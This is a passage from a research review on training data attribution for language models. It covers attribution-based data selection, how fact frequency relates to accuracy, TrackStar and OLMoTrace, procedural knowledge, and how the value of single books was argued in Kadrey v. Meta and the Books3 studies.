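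Several experiments support this defence. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) used six methods to choose 1,000 training examples for each of many language tasks, and five of the methods beat random choice. In *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026), 10 percent of the texts in a pool of 50,000 were good. Good texts made up 65 percent of those selected by the gradient method TrackStar and 88 percent of those selected by the paper's own method. But the word search reached 64 percent, so TrackStar's gradients added almost nothing to matching shared words.

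The scores don't have to come from the exact model either. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) scored Wikipedia text with GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it on that text, and kept the top 60 percent each time. The model trained about equally well on either selection.

Gains over random choice can be small. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026), fine-tuning on the method's top-ranked 5 percent of examples beat fine-tuning on a random 5 percent by 2.1 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 1.0 for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-4B, the random 5 percent beat the full set by 1.1 points, so about half of the method's improvement over fine-tuning on the full set came from using less data.

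Matlin and colleagues accept that current scores contain errors and need separate checks. They think the case for attribution is strongest when helpful and harmful texts within one category cancel out, because a filter for the whole category would miss the difference. The worked examples in Lee and colleagues' experiment fit this description, but a developer could not have reused the list of helpful blocks in the next run. Choosing texts during the run avoids that problem. Deng and colleagues scored candidate texts at each step by their estimated effect a few updates later, and this matched or beat selection based on scores from a complete earlier run in all four of their settings. The best number of updates to look ahead rose from 5 to 25 as the learning rate fell.

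Matlin and colleagues also say they would be proved wrong if rules derived from attribution failed to beat simpler filters when both get the same total computation, including the computation spent on scoring. This standard is demanding because scoring can take so long. In the experiment with 1,000 examples per task, the gradient methods chose better data than methods based on text similarity, but choosing it took longer than training on all the data.

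## What can be read off finished models

For a large model, researchers usually have only one finished set of weights and, at best, a copy of the training text. They can compare what the text contains with what the model answers correctly, compute attribution scores, or search the text for phrases from the model's answers. Since nobody varied the text on purpose, this evidence rules out fewer alternative explanations than a controlled experiment would.

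### How often a fact appears

Language models answer questions about common facts better than questions about rare ones. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured this difference by counting the training documents relevant to each question, using a program that recognises the names of people, places and things. For the question of which city Dante was born in, a document counted if it mentioned both Dante and Florence.

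BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 percent of quiz questions correctly when its training data contained about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when it contained 10,000. On a second set of questions, human annotators who were given the background text did best on those with few relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder.

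Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents cause the correct answers. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web pages, and then trained another after removing the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30 percent of C4. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, because the original model could rarely answer those.

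The frequency curve gives a naive estimate of the value of one mention. BLOOM's score rose 30 points over a thousandfold increase in relevant documents, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase. If there were already n relevant documents, one more would then add about 10 / (n ln 10), or 4.3/n, points. That is 0.43 points at 10 documents and 0.0004 points at 10,000.

These figures are averages over many questions, so they don't show the effect of any single document. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that one more document lets the model answer one additional question in about 230 and has no visible effect on the rest. The document counts are also rough. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 relevant documents by hand, only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something useful.

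The subjects of common facts also appear in more contexts and wordings than those of rare facts. This probably helps the model too, and one extra document would not reproduce it. Comparing models trained on different collections doesn't easily separate these influences, because the same facts tend to be common in all of them. Across five collections, the rank correlations between document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. The retraining test avoided much of this problem, but it removed all of a question's documents at once, so it measured their combined effect.

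Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion weights to answer questions about rare facts well. That now looks doubtful as an estimate of the size needed to store such facts, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly all the facts in a later test. But the two models still failed to recall many of them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of later work, describes persistent failures on rarely mentioned knowledge even though larger models do better on average.

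### Passages that state a fact and passages that influence the answer

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model learns a fact from the passages that state it. The study applied an attribution method called TrackStar to the entire training collection of a model with 8 billion weights. The model had made two passes over this collection, C4, which has 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens.

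TrackStar starts from the gradient of each passage and each question at the finished weights. It divides every entry by that weight's typical gradient size, which the optimizer has already recorded, and shortens the result to 65,536 numbers. It then reduces the directions that many gradients share, such as those that reflect the form of the questions, and scales each gradient to length 1. The score is the dot product of the two results:

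score(s, q) = Ḡ_s · Ḡ_q

The scaling prevents long passages from scoring highly merely because their gradients are large. The shortened gradients for C4 filled 87 terabytes.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched for passages related to 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. They checked whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one step on a single passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

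| Search method | Facts stated by at least one of the top ten passages | Average change in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BM25) | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Similar meaning (Gecko) | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11 |

The word search was much better at finding statements of the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the answer about two and a half times as much. In a separate test on sentences from Wikipedia, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

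Some of the influential passages contain only a hint of the answer. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was about a professor in California named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have learned to associate the first name with Ethiopia. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Other results look like noise, such as the top passage for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, which advertised a podcast about comics.

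The influence test favours TrackStar to some extent, because both the test and the score concern one more training step on the finished model. Passages that state a fact the model already knows well may have little further effect. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suggest this as one reason why fewer of the top passages stated the fact when the fact was very common. So the experiment doesn't establish that the hints originally taught the model its answers.

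TrackStar's top passages contained the facts more often with larger models and longer training. The method can also help explain apparent mistakes. The 8-billion-weight model answered 1,592 of the questions incorrectly, and for 28.5 percent of these, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of those answers were correct in another sense. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, but London also has a Victoria Park.

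### Facts and procedures

A model that solves a problem might have learned the answer from one document, or a method from many. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of either in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They used influence functions with EK-FAC to score 5 million 512-token documents sampled from the training text. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved finding the slope of a line for both models, plus two-step arithmetic for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one.

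Ruis and colleagues searched each question's 500 highest-scoring documents for the answer. They found it for 55 percent of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30 percent of those put to the larger one, which were more obscure. For mathematical questions, they found it twice with the smaller model, each time spread over separate documents, and never with the larger one.

The documents that scored highly for a mathematics question often showed how to solve that kind of problem. Ruis and colleagues found code or equations for calculating a slope among the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One such document was a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). A document that scored highly for one slope question also tended to score highly for others with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions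 showed no such correlation.

Similar wording could produce that correlation without any shared procedure. Ruis and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They attributed part of the original correlation, though, to the way the models laid out their steps.

The results depend on which documents were in the sample. If a sample contains one document in a thousand, and only 100 documents in the full training text matter for a question, the sample has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. The models might then rely on rare documents that Ruis and colleagues never scored. They consider this unlikely, partly because they found intermediate answers for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in sampled documents ranked below the top 500.

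That reply is weaker than it seems. Documents with these answers could have low scores because the model was already good at such simple arithmetic. For slopes and linear equations, the search found answers to only three intermediate steps outside the top documents. The evidence that procedures matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that the models did not use available answers.

It is also unclear whether the individual documents matter or only their kind. Code was overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents. This resembles the worked examples in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where scores for single blocks did not carry over to other runs. Ruis and colleagues checked their method by removing high-scoring examples and retraining, but only for fine-tuning. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random examples. *Procedural Pretraining*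 (2026) tests a related idea by changing the training itself. Starting with abstract, algorithmic data improved later training on ordinary text, but this data was artificial and did not include documents that explain a method.

### Support and cause

A text supports an answer if a reader could infer the answer from it. It caused the answer if the model would have answered differently without it. A web page published after training can support an answer but can't have caused it. The passage about the Californian professor may have influenced the answer about Shumye's death, but a careful reader wouldn't accept it as evidence.

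OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute, makes it easy to confuse the two. It highlights phrases in a model's response that also occur word for word in the model's training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search through 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens that takes about 4.5 seconds per response. The search is fast because the tool sorts the positions in the training text in advance, in dictionary-like order, by the text that follows each one.

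OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a response that match the model's training text and don't run past the end of a sentence. It keeps those with the rarest combinations of tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace showed training documents with the same words. In another, it found a calculation from a competition problem in the post-training text.

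Such a match shows that the words were in the training data. The document may quote a claim in order to reject it, or come from an unreliable website. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output, as supporting evidence or as citations. A reader has to read a document to judge whether it supports the answer, and even then can't tell whether the model would have answered differently without it.

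The tool's design rests on the assumption that training text with the same words as the output is likely to have influenced it. The TrackStar results only partly support this. Passages chosen for shared words raised the probability of the right answer, but by less than half as much as passages chosen by gradients.

A text can also be the source of an output without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code broke the matches into short fragments that many programs share. After the renaming, OLMoTrace was much worse than another search method at finding the true source for stretches longer than 15 tokens.

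The most important part of a response may have no match at all. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgements by a version of OLMo 2 with 32 billion weights. About 86 percent of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and 1 percent in the decision. A decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning before it, which would explain some of the difference.

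### What one book is worth in court

The value of a single text became a legal argument in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. A *Vanity Fair* article, quoted by Vincent in an April 2025 blog post, reports that a witness for Meta found that a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 percent, and described the change as no different from noise.

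The quoted passage doesn't give the size of the model, the length of training, the names of the benchmarks or the number of runs. It is also unclear whether 0.06 percent means percentage points or a share of the score. Vincent stresses that such a number means little without these details, especially without the variation between experiments. By the earlier calculation, detecting an effect of 0.06 points could take more than 2,000 training runs. An experiment with a few runs would therefore produce a result indistinguishable from noise whether or not the book had that effect.

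Meta argued that no market for licensing individual books would develop because each one has little marginal value. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) counters that publishers can sell licences to many books at once. It cites a Meta strategy document of June 2024 that set a goal of getting 10 to 20 percent of the text for Llama 4 through licences, and another that described negotiations with 14 rights holders. The plaintiffs selected this evidence to support their case, but it does suggest that Meta considered buying text in bulk practical.

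The authors also pointed to memorization. Dr. Ungar, another of Meta's experts, had testified that under conditions designed to make reconstruction easy, on average one passage of roughly 50 tokens per book could be reconstructed with some probability. This is evidence that the books left a trace in the model, but it doesn't measure what they added to its abilities.

In June 2025, Judge Chhabria ruled that Meta's copying of these authors' books for training was fair use. According to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025), the judge said his ruling meant only that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and failed to support the right one, which concerned harm to the market for their books. He said he was not declaring Meta's use of copyrighted works lawful in general. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, notes that the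 ruling binds only the thirteen authors because the case was not a class action.

The court accepted that more good text makes a better model, but did not decide how much a book is worth as training data. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the court's reason for finding that Meta reasonably needed to copy whole books. The *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper, quotes the court's view that a whole book does more to train a model than half of one. The effect could still be too small to measure, but this view fits poorly with the argument that a single book is worthless. The ruling left open the claim that Meta distributed pirated books while downloading them. As of April 2026, AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed a hearing on that claim for February 2027.

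### A natural experiment with pirated books

General benchmarks contain few questions about any one book, so it is better to look for a book's effect by asking about the book itself. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tested GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models on 12,916 books, some of which were in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers could use for training. The test was a name cloze, in which a model has to fill in a name missing from a passage.

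A simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading, because the books in Books3 may be more popular and therefore easier to recognise. Jia and Nagaraj instead made use of the fact that Books3 covers some publication years better than others. In its simplest form, the method works like this (the numbers are invented). Suppose Books3 contains 60 percent of the books from one year and 20 percent from another, and models fill in 2 percentage points more names for books from the first year. If the year affects accuracy only through Books3, the effect of being in the collection is

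2 / (0.60 − 0.20) = 5 percentage points

Jia and Nagaraj found that models were significantly more accurate on books in Books3. The gains were larger for less popular books and differed between models. The estimate is based on whether a book is in Books3, and it doesn't directly measure the effect of training on the book because some developers of closed models don't disclose whether they trained on the collection.

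Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, reports the gain as roughly 21 to 23 percent for some models and regards it as an artifact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. The definition is too narrow to measure general ability, since filling in a character's name has little to do with solving most problems, but that doesn't undermine the finding that access to a book helps with questions about that book. The objection to the method is stronger, because a book's age can also affect how much other people have written about it. If the figures are relative gains, the absolute gains may also be small. For example, a 22 percent gain would raise an accuracy of 5 percent only to 6.1 percent.

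The larger effect for less popular books is to be expected, because reviews, quotations and extra copies can teach a model the names in a famous novel even if one copy is missing. *Memorization* (2025) found that researchers could extract more text from a model for popular books, and attributed this to likely duplication in the training data. A model may therefore learn a famous book better than an obscure one while depending less on any single copy.

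### Small alone, large together

Training on a book can greatly improve a model's score on questions about that book while barely changing its score on a general benchmark. As an invented example, suppose a benchmark has 5,000 questions and a model can answer three of them only if it has trained on a certain book. Removing the book from the training data lowers the score by 3/5,000, or 0.06 percentage points. The same removal could clearly lower the score on a test of 100 questions about the book.

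| Training text | General benchmark | Questions about one book |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 70.00% | 60% |
| Without that book | 69.94% | 10% |
| Without any books | 60.00% | 5% |

The last row doesn't follow from the others. In 2022, Meta downloaded more than two million books from LibGen, a library of pirated texts. If each book contributed 0.06 points and the effects added up, the total would be more than 120,000 points on a 100-point scale. The effects must therefore overlap, or most must be far smaller. If thousands of books teach the same skill, they may matter only as a group, like the worked examples in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

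Meta tested books as a group. In its reply brief, Meta (2025) states that it used the LibGen books from 2022 to test how such text affects performance on standard benchmarks. The authors' brief quotes an internal note that called the benefit of LibGen fiction "negligible", but some months later Meta decided to train on LibGen. The authors argued that pirated books had made Meta's models only marginally better relative to some competitors. A large joint effect is possible, but these filings don't demonstrate one. A benchmark of short questions might also miss what novels contribute to a model's writing.

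Vincent argues that experiments alone can't determine which group of texts to measure when the purpose is payment. The relevant effect is that of one book if every author bargains alone, but that of a publisher's whole catalogue if the publisher can withhold all of it. Vincent therefore recommends estimating the value of text for firms, groups of firms and whole sectors of the economy rather than for single books.
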